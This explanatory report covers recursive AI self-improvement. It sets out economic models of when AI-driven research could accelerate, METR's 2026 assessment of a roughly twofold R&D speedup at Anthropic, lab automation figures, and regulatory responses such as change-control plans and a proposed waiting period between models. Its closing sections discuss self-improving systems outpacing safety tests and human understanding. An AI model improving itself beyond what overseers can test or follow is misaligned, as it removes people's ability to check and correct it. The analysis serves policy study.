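Most of the ranges include values above and below 1, so they are compatible with either acceleration or slowdown. They disagree largely because of the numerator, the rate at which AI software gets more efficient. Estimates of that rate run from about 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year for everything that goes into a modern one. If research triples every year, these figures give ratios of 0.4 and 2.1.

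Applying these ratios to a future in which machines do the research raises another problem. Progress is mostly attributed to researchers in these ratios, but AI companies also bought far more computers for the researchers to use over the same years.

### Can extra researchers make up for scarce computers?

AI research needs people or machines to think of ideas, and computers to test them. Once machines do the thinking, better software increases the number of thinkers without adding computers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked how well more thinking can make up for a shortage of computers.

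Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily a laboratory would switch between employees and computing as their relative prices change. If the price of computing halved relative to wages, a laboratory with an elasticity of 2.58 would use six times as much computing per employee. With an elasticity of zero, it would not change the mix, just as a taxi company needs one driver per car whatever cars cost.

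Whitfill and Wu show that the condition for an explosion depends on whether the elasticity is above or below one. If it is above one, the condition is still that $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. If it is below one, an unlimited number of machine researchers can raise research output only so far, because they all share the same limited computers. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because in that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without help from AI.

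They estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured computing in the ordinary way, the elasticity was 2.58, which means researchers can replace computing fairly easily. When they instead counted how many experiments a laboratory could run at the scale of its largest models, it was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

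The two answers differ because the largest models kept growing. Computing got much cheaper, but an experiment on the scale of the newest model got more expensive. Better software doesn't help with this, because it makes the experiments and the final training run more efficient in the same proportion.

Neither answer is reliable. Both come from only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. They say their results hold up across several checks, but in one that calculated computing prices differently, the higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

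In practice, the answer depends on how much a small experiment reveals about a large model. If a test at a thousandth of the full scale gives the right answer, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full-scale test. A fixed advantage like this doesn't change the condition for an explosion. But if machine researchers kept getting better at learning from small tests, the shortage of experiments would ease as they improved. Chollet's objection about surroundings also depends on how much small tests reveal, because access to experiments is the part of a designer's surroundings that is hardest to replace with thinking alone.

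### When people still do some of the work

The growth formula assumes that machines do all the research. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, models the earlier stage, when people still do some of it. He objects to treating research as a single quantity, because that would imply that enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

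His model splits AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing gets done on those tasks. Progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit research output. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the tasks instantly. If every project needs the tasks in fixed proportions, people can concentrate on the remaining 10 percent, and output rises tenfold but no further. Under Tadepalli's central assumption, that extra work on some tasks can partly make up for less on others, the limit is about 370-fold.

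If only capability improves and no computers are added, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. The horizon doubled about every 131 days after 2023. He attributes 46 percent of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work people still do. If people still did 40 percent of the work, one doubling would leave them with 16 percent and the next with 6.4 percent.

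On these figures the return for capability is 3.45, well above the required value of one. Efficiency is the tighter constraint at 1.07. Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges that cover the published evidence, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are too uncertain to estimate that probability. Much of the uncertainty comes from how fast efficiency improves. None of the combinations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth.

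The result for capability may look more reliable than it is, because Tadepalli has to assume that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. But deciding which of two experiments to run may take an expert five minutes and still be harder to automate than a day of programming. His model also leaves out shortages of computers for experiments or training. Requiring enough computers as a third condition could only lower the 49 percent figure.

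### Is the loop strong enough now?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a way to test the loop without knowing every detail of how research works. Its diagram of the process uses arrows to connect quantities such as software efficiency, AI capability and the pace of research. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the quantity before it rises by 1 percent. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it.

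Suppose a 1 percent gain in efficiency makes AI 2 percent more capable, and each percent of capability raises the output of new software improvements by 0.3 percent. The loop's strength is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Efficiency also affects research directly, because existing ideas can help people find new ones but leave fewer to find. This net effect might be 0.5. Because the total, 1.1, is more than one, the percentage growth rate rises as efficiency rises, with no extra people or computers. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. If either link in the loop were half as strong, the total would be 0.8 and growth would slow.

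Because the factors multiply, great progress in one may achieve little. A model could become far more capable, but if laboratories cannot turn its abilities into better software, the product of the factors stays small.

To apply the test to real systems, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. They estimate from past data that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They also estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling research roughly doubles efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain in capability must therefore roughly double the amount of effective research. They put the threshold at 15 percent more research per point.

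Nobody has directly measured how much engineers' productivity rises with each point, so this is a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well short of the 15 percent threshold. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach it.

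Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, though it seems to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineering is only part of research, so the true return may be well under 9 percent. But the threshold is just as uncertain. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, one of the estimates they list, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, and the rough estimate of 9 percent would be enough. If it grows 2.5 times a year, another estimate they list, the threshold is 18 percent.

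The average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the newest points may be worth more than 9 percent each. The return on the latest models is therefore the most useful thing to measure, but laboratories have published little of the data needed to measure it.

### Acceleration in some abilities but not others

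The loop needs AI that is good at improving AI software, but not AI that can run a hotel or diagnose an illness. Cunningham and colleagues call the first ability narrow and the second broad, and show that, of the two, only narrow ability affects whether self-improvement accelerates. Software efficiency could therefore rise rapidly while the economy hardly changed. They consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, because computers can check software and mathematics quickly, and most other work is harder to check. Narrow gains could still spread to other work. For example, a system working only on benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost every task.

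Even within AI software, progress may come in spurts. Speeding up one process can save no more than that process's share of the training time, as with the routine that AlphaEvolve sped up. If AI can speed up only some processes, the loop might meet the condition for acceleration for a while, until the other processes stopped the acceleration. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

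Better software may also be useful only with bigger computers. Research by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that many advances in AI software help large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability depends on whichever is smaller, the quality of the algorithms or the amount of computing power used for training. In that case, machine researchers with a fixed stock of computers would eventually gain nothing from inventing better algorithms. Past advances may exaggerate this problem, because companies that expected to keep buying more computers had little reason to look for algorithms that work well without additional ones.

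All these tests keep the number of computers fixed, but in reality it grows. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which make AI better still. In the equations, this economic loop adds to the strength of the software loop, so the two together might pass the threshold when neither would alone. The economic loop is slower because it requires new data centres, which local people can block. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

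### Delay and the size of the threshold

Software improvements don't help the next round until someone has tested them, trained a new model and put it to work. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds this delay to the model. His condition for acceleration resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, which counts how many people each patient infects:

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

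Here $a$ is how much a small gain in capability could raise the productivity of later research, $\chi$ is the share of that benefit that survives review, testing and training, and $\sigma$ is how much harder research becomes after the gain. Suppose a gain could make later research 3 percent more productive, half of that benefit survives, and the remaining problems are 2 percent harder. Then $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the effect of the gain fades from one round to the next. If the laboratory gets better at checking and using what its AI produces, so that 80 percent of the benefit survives, $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ rises to 1.2 and the effect grows, even though the AI is no more capable than before.

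The delay doesn't appear in this formula, so a laboratory that takes two years to build each model can be above the threshold while one that takes a month is below it. The delay does limit the speed of growth. However much research a laboratory does, the effect of an early gain can multiply by at most $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ in each cycle. With a value of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the effect grows by at most 44 percent a year and takes almost two years to double. With a one-month cycle, it could grow almost ninefold in a year. This limit also rules out the growth formula's absurd results, in which doublings took less than a day.

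In Burtsev's model, the speed of progress is poor evidence of whether a system has crossed the threshold. Spending more money or hiring more people speeds up progress without changing $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$, and a value just above one produces very little acceleration at first.

The value can also fall back below one. Burtsev assumes that each general approach to AI has a limit, and that research gets harder as a system approaches it. Acceleration then ends unless someone finds a new approach, which can start another burst. Sunehag describes a similar pattern, in which a new method develops slowly, spreads fast and then yields less and less until another takes over.

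A burst could still matter a great deal. Burtsev ran simulations in which AI reaches human level halfway to the limit and superhuman level 80 percent of the way there. With no feedback from AI to research, he set human level at 24 years, and superhuman level followed 72 years later. Weak feedback that never crossed the threshold brought superhuman level forward by 22 years. The strongest feedback he tried cut the gap between human and superhuman level to less than six months. These results are illustrations, not forecasts, because he chose the milestones himself and no one has measured the strength of the feedback.

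His model also allows for several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose each gain at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 of a further gain there and 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory alone would be below the threshold, but each gain now leads to 1.1 further gains across the two, so their combined progress would accelerate.

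## How much is AI speeding up AI development today?

In autumn 2026, METR, the outside organisation that devised the time horizon, spent eleven weeks going through Anthropic's records and saw some of the company's private figures on how much AI already helps the people who build it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the extra speed, perhaps 80 percent. Both figures are judgments by METR's staff, and outsiders can check only part of the evidence behind them.

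### What METR saw

METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and worked from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

The blogger thezvi reproduces METR's list of the data in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient training had become, headcount, the computing used for training, lines of code, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. METR's staff did not try the unreleased models, and Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they never asked to.

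In return, Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

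METR writes that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit the pieces together. thezvi nonetheless reads METR as implying that this evidence must be stronger than the published part. Most of METR's team came to believe the "twice as fast" estimate, but the team did not fully agree on it.

### A bend in a graph

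The main published evidence is a graph of AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted Anthropic's models by date and found that the slope after October 2025 is 1.9 times as steep as the slope before it. A reader, dprkay (2026), reworked the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong and put the newer trend at 29 points a year, so the older one must have been about 15.

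Press accounts give several different ranges for the speed-up, because METR published several. They answer different questions:

| Speed compared with the earlier rate | What the figure describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | METR's main analysis of AECI scores |
| 1.5–2.8 | 95 percent confidence interval for that analysis |
| 1.1–2.9 | Results under other ways of analysing the benchmarks |
| 1.4 | Result when models from all developers are included |
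| About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise | The team's overall judgment, including redacted evidence |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

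That assumption matters because ability has no natural unit. Suppose four successive models score 50, 73, 88 and 95 percent on a benchmark. If the difficulty of the benchmark's questions follows a logistic distribution, these scores represent three almost equal steps in ability. If it follows a normal distribution, the last step is roughly a fifth smaller than the first. The same scores can therefore indicate steady progress or a slowdown, depending on which distribution is assumed.

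The figure of 1.4 raises a different doubt, and Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the other developers' scores a poor basis for comparison. Ramez Naam leans towards a version of the first explanation. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he grants that Anthropic has accelerated but attributes much of the acceleration to the company catching up with the frontier.

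A single jump could also look like a faster pace. A 14-point jump on top of the old rate of 15 points a year would have produced the same 29-point gain, but the following year's gain would be 15 points again. An obvious candidate for such a jump is the arrival of Anthropic's larger Mythos models in spring 2026. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits the graph quite well. On that reading, Anthropic did speed up, but by less than METR's main figure.

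The strongest evidence against a one-time jump comes from models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. thezvi concedes that with public models alone, one could still argue for a jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The three newer data points make a lasting change in the rate more likely. They may not be fully independent of the others, though, since dprkay notices that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models and suspects that they are variants of those models.

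Epoch AI, the research group that designed the original index, had already found faster progress across the industry in three of four measures. The data fit best with two separate trends, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A new technique can therefore speed up measured progress even if AI isn't contributing to research. But reasoning models don't explain an acceleration in October 2025 very well, because they had been on the market for about a year by then.

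### One company, two thresholds of "two"

Small differences around a twofold speedup matter because Anthropic has made it a threshold for what its safety policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the test in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's automation of research must be a plausible cause.

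In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate of just under two, but said the company might plausibly be above two already. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has now crossed it. The company says in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so the graph alone doesn't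 show whether the company is above or below two.

### Where the 80 percent comes from

To attribute the extra speed to AI, METR first had to account for other things that improve models, most obviously training compute. Anthropic keeps increasing the compute it uses for training, but it did so before October 2025 too, so compute could explain a faster pace only if that growth had sped up. METR had the company's figures and is confident that this was not the cause.

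Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could also have sped up AI development. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, from the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez explains that METR gives these causes less weight today because they may have started the rise but do not explain why it has lasted. AI's help has grown over the same months, so it is the more likely reason the pace has stayed high.

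This is an argument by elimination, so it is weaker if it leaves out other possible causes. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the largest factor, and the staff had no agreed view of AI's share. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, since a company can also spend more on people, data and experiments. METR had data on some of these, but most of its reasoning from that data to the 80 percent figure is redacted.

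If we take 80 percent as AI's share of the extra speed, a company that doubled its pace would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI would have added the other 0.8. AI would have added only 0.24 if the true pace is 1.3 times the old one, and 1.6 if it is three times. So even if METR has the share exactly right, AI's contribution could vary almost sevenfold across the range of speedups that would not surprise METR.

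Brinsa cites an interviewed researcher who said that some experiments were never run in the past because each took a day or two to program. Now that AI writes the code, staff try far more ideas. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the speed-up comes from this kind of assistance and only a little from AI working alone. People remain in control of the research. McCandlish reads METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, though staff described early signs of more independent work in some parts of training.

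### Twelve times as productive

The largest number in METR's assessment comes from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff voted with emoji. They said that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work in October, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR trusts this number the least of those in its assessment and calls the polls very loose evidence.

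METR had already objected to a similar staff survey in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". It also cited its own research, in which it had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these.

It is hard to measure how much AI speeds up software developers. METR has run a trial that compares how long developers take over tasks with and without AI, but by February 2026 many were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without it. Those who benefit most from AI are probably among those who refuse, so the trial probably underestimates the speed-up. METR (2026) had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. It believed that AI now helped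 developers more than in early 2025, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

Lines of code are also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. A July note by METR (2026) explains why a large rise in lines of code may mean a much smaller rise in research output. AI may use more than twice as many lines for the same function. It also makes people enormously faster at writing low-stakes code that they would never have written by hand, and this code may be worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as their usual code. Researchers may also write some code because it is fun.

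Even a true twelvefold gain at the desk would not make models improve twelve times as fast. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still wait days for a free computer, and ten quick experiments can all fail. Cotra works through the conversion in the other direction, from a doubled pace to the help that researchers must be getting:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute half. If computing keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total.
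2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of the work. Tripling it takes nine times as much.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months at the new pace, researchers need more help still.

Cotra allows for only a two- to threefold speed-up in algorithms, which gives four to nine times as much work at the start and perhaps ten times by now. She notes that this is surprisingly close to the staff's figure of 12.

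The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the conversion is uncertain. In its July note, METR guesses that overall research and development would go twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. That is close to what the square root in Cotra's second step gives on its own. The two estimates differ almost threefold in how much help is needed to double the pace, so a poll result of four would also have agreed with one of them.

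### What the laboratories count

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published their own measures. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leads" refers to AL4, a level on the company's own scale at which Claude works under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to decide which work qualified for that level.

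If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest exactly as before, research would take 74 percent as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to help with the work that people lead, which is where Anthropic's staff say most of the benefit comes from. Still, Claude's share rose strikingly fast, from 1 to 26 percent in six months. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, projects from Anthropic's automation data that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. He assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to hand over than the first.

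In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had still stepped in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

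Anthropic's measure depends on who leads the work and OpenAI's on what a system can finish, so we can't compare the two companies' figures. We also can't tell from either measure how much sooner the next model will arrive. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says AI is speeding up its work but that the company has not yet reached recursive self-improvement.

### Real work is harder than benchmarks

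Naam objects that benchmarks consist of tidy problems, because testers have to be able to grade them, while the work inside a laboratory is messier. He relies on data showing how often AI succeeded at real tasks of different lengths, which OpenAI published in September and updated in November, and on a similar chart from Google.

At OpenAI, AI succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, and at Google on tasks of about nine minutes. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment by Naam, because some failures were due to ambiguous requests or faulty tools. Estimates made by converting a model's capability index into METR's time horizon are much longer: roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times the real-world figure) and six hours for Google (41 times). Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew far more slowly between June and October than such estimates predicted.

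Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times its tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for this could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold, but it can't explain the slower growth, which is the stronger part of Naam's argument.

Naam's evidence and METR's are compatible because a tool can be unreliable and still save time. Suppose a task takes an engineer an hour, and an agent that attempts it in the background succeeds half the time. If checking the result takes ten minutes, the engineer spends an average of 40 minutes per task, ten on checking and 30 on redoing the work when the agent fails. The work goes 1.5 times as fast, even though the agent is too unreliable to leave unsupervised. Naam's figures count against forecasts that AI will soon take over whole projects,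 but much less against the claim that people with AI are getting more done.

Agents have done worst on whole research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote those papers then judged the agents' results and rejected both. Two cases are very few, and newer models have come out since, but the results fit what Anthropic's staff told METR. Agents can build and run experiments, but humans still seem to provide most of the judgment about which experiments are worth running and what the results mean.

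Evidence that no laboratory controls would be useful. In August, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked at public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. These records have the advantage of counting finished results, but they would miss any method that a laboratory keeps secret, and a rise in mathematical discoveries need not mean that anyone is building better models faster. Tests of public models are also running into difficulties. In a METR post from late November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

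### A higher speed and a growing one

If METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, Anthropic's progress would be faster than before. But a one-time speedup is not recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, which requires AI's help to keep growing because of the progress it brings.

A one-time increase in the amount of research speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose that, in the growth model from the previous section, λ and β are both 0.6 and growth in staff and budgets triples the amount of research every year. If AI suddenly multiplied research by 3.2 and then improved no further, the pace of progress would immediately double. It would fall to 1.35 times the old pace after one year and about 1.15 times after two, because the laboratory would be using up the easier ideas faster.

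| AI's contribution after the first 3.2-fold rise | Pace at the start | Pace after one year |
|---|---|---|
| stays at 3.2-fold | 2 | 1.35 |
| triples within the year, to 9.5-fold | 2 | 2 |
| grows faster than that | 2 | more than 2 |

The middle row describes a real feedback loop, in which better models help more and the extra help makes up for new ideas getting harder to find. Progress would be faster than before, but it would not keep accelerating. So if the pace has stayed high for a year, that is some evidence that AI's contribution is growing, but not that it is growing fast enough to raise the pace further.

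The Slack polls are emoji votes that measure people's sense of their own productivity. Their results doubled within months, but AI's actual contribution may be growing more slowly. AI may also have been the main cause for a shorter period than the graph suggests, perhaps only part of the year, because METR thinks other causes were important in late 2025.

Cotra expects the last row. She argues that researchers will get more and more help from models as they improve, and a naive extrapolation then reaches superintelligence within a year. METR is more guarded. It saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, and it thinks there is a significant risk of further acceleration. It also says that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Outsiders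 have also predicted this poorly. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR says it may be underestimating the acceleration, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have recently risen again. The published graph bends only once, in October 2025, when its slope rises from about 15 points a year to about 29. If AI's help with research is now compounding faster than new ideas are getting harder to find, later models should make the slope steeper again without a matching rise in hiring or computing.

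## How could self-improving systems be disruptive, and what limits are being set?

Self-improving systems can cause disruption, meaning change that people and institutions struggle to absorb, without the continually accelerating progress that an intelligence explosion requires. A system that improves at a steady rate, or just keeps changing, can make a safety test out of date, drive competitors out of a market or outpace the law.

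Safety test results apply only to the version tested, so they go out of date when the system changes. Cursor replaces its Composer model about every five hours, so by the end of a week-long test, the version being tested would have been replaced more than thirty times. An improvement on average can also hide a fault. If a program's accuracy rises from 90 to 94 percent for nine tenths of its users but falls to 74 percent for the rest, its overall accuracy still rises to 92 percent.

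### Do data advantages last?

A company with more users gathers more data, which can improve its product and attract still more users. Whether this shuts out competitors depends on how much the extra data is worth.

Suppose mistakes caused by a lack of data fall with the square root of the number of users. A company with 10,000 users makes one such mistake per 100 requests, and a rival with 100,000 makes 0.32. If both grow a thousandfold, the rates fall to 0.03 and 0.01 per 100. The rival still has ten times as much data, but the difference is now about one mistake per 4,600 requests, which few customers would notice.

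In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019), Patrick Bajari, then Amazon's chief economist, and colleagues tested whether more data improved the company's weekly sales forecasts. Forecasts for a product improved as Amazon collected more weeks of sales for it, though each extra week helped less. Adding more products to a category made almost no difference. A large catalogue therefore gave Amazon little advantage in forecasting sales of any one product, though this may not hold for other companies or tasks.

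An advantage in data can last for rare cases. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Tobias Klein and colleagues compared a small search engine with Google. The small engine did about as well on popular searches, and most of the overall gap came from unusual ones, for which it had little data. An advantage can also last when data goes stale quickly, as traffic reports do, or when the data concerns one customer and a rival can't buy it. The advantage fades faster where anyone can generate good data with an automatic checker, as in programming.

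Customers also have to respond to the better product. If 10 percent more users make a product 1 percent better, and that brings in 3 percent more users, each round of growth is less than a third of the one before. Growth stops once the company has about 14 percent more users. If the same improvement brought in 12 percent more users, the company's lead would keep growing until it ran out of customers or useful data.

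### When institutions are slower

AI can also outpace the institutions that must deal with it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in only four years. Making a law can take about as long. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out between those dates, and the Act's main duties for high-risk systems still do not apply.

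This gap would exist even if AI progressed at a constant rate, as long as it progressed faster than schools rewrite exams or parliaments pass laws. Faster progress would widen it. Scientific American reported Anthropic's warning that recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

### Approving a product that keeps learning

Regulators can partly address the problem of tests going out of date by approving future changes along with the product. The AI Act does this for high-risk systems, which under the 2024 text include medical software that needs an outside body's approval.

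Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, makers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. A change to a learning system does not count as substantial if the maker set it out in advance and documented it for the first assessment.

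The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device and, once the FDA has authorised both, make the planned changes without a new application. Under the agency's 2024 guidance, a plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application.

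The maker of a program that flags chest scans for possible lung cancer might want to retrain it every three months on data from the hospitals that use it. If the program flags 90 of every 100 patients with cancer, and the hospitals biopsy the patients it flags and record everyone else as healthy, then ten of every 100 cancers enter the new training data labeled healthy.

Retraining then teaches the program to ignore scans like those ten. If the next version finds only 81 cancers in 100, the hospitals will record 81, and the program will appear to have found every one. The predictive policing software had the same kind of feedback loop. To prevent this, the maker should settle the following before approval:

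1. What may change. The weights might, for example, but not the type of cancer, the kinds of scanner or the age range of the patients.
2. Where the labels come from. Doctors could check a random sample of unflagged scans, and hospitals could report cancers that appear within a year.
3. How retraining works, including how many old scans to mix in so that the program does not forget rare tumours.
4. What a new version must achieve on scans that never enter training, both overall and for each group of patients.
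5. Who approves an update, how hospitals find out about it and how quickly the maker can restore the previous version.

The fourth item is easy to get wrong. With only 100 cancers in the test set, a program whose true detection rate is 90 percent will usually score between 84 and 96 percent. With 1,000, the range narrows to about 88 to 92 percent. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a useless update will pass by luck. If each has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 will pass is 64 percent. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test scans.

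Plans like this work when retraining changes the program but the retraining procedure stays fixed. If the program could rewrite that procedure, its maker could no longer describe the changes beforehand. Product approval also comes too late to control how AI companies build their models, because a company can use a new model to develop the next one before it sells either.

### A wait between one model and the next

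On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement as one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. He suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially. He wants to prevent what he calls "full RSI", in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.

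Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. During that time, the company can still use the model for alignment, security and safety work, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

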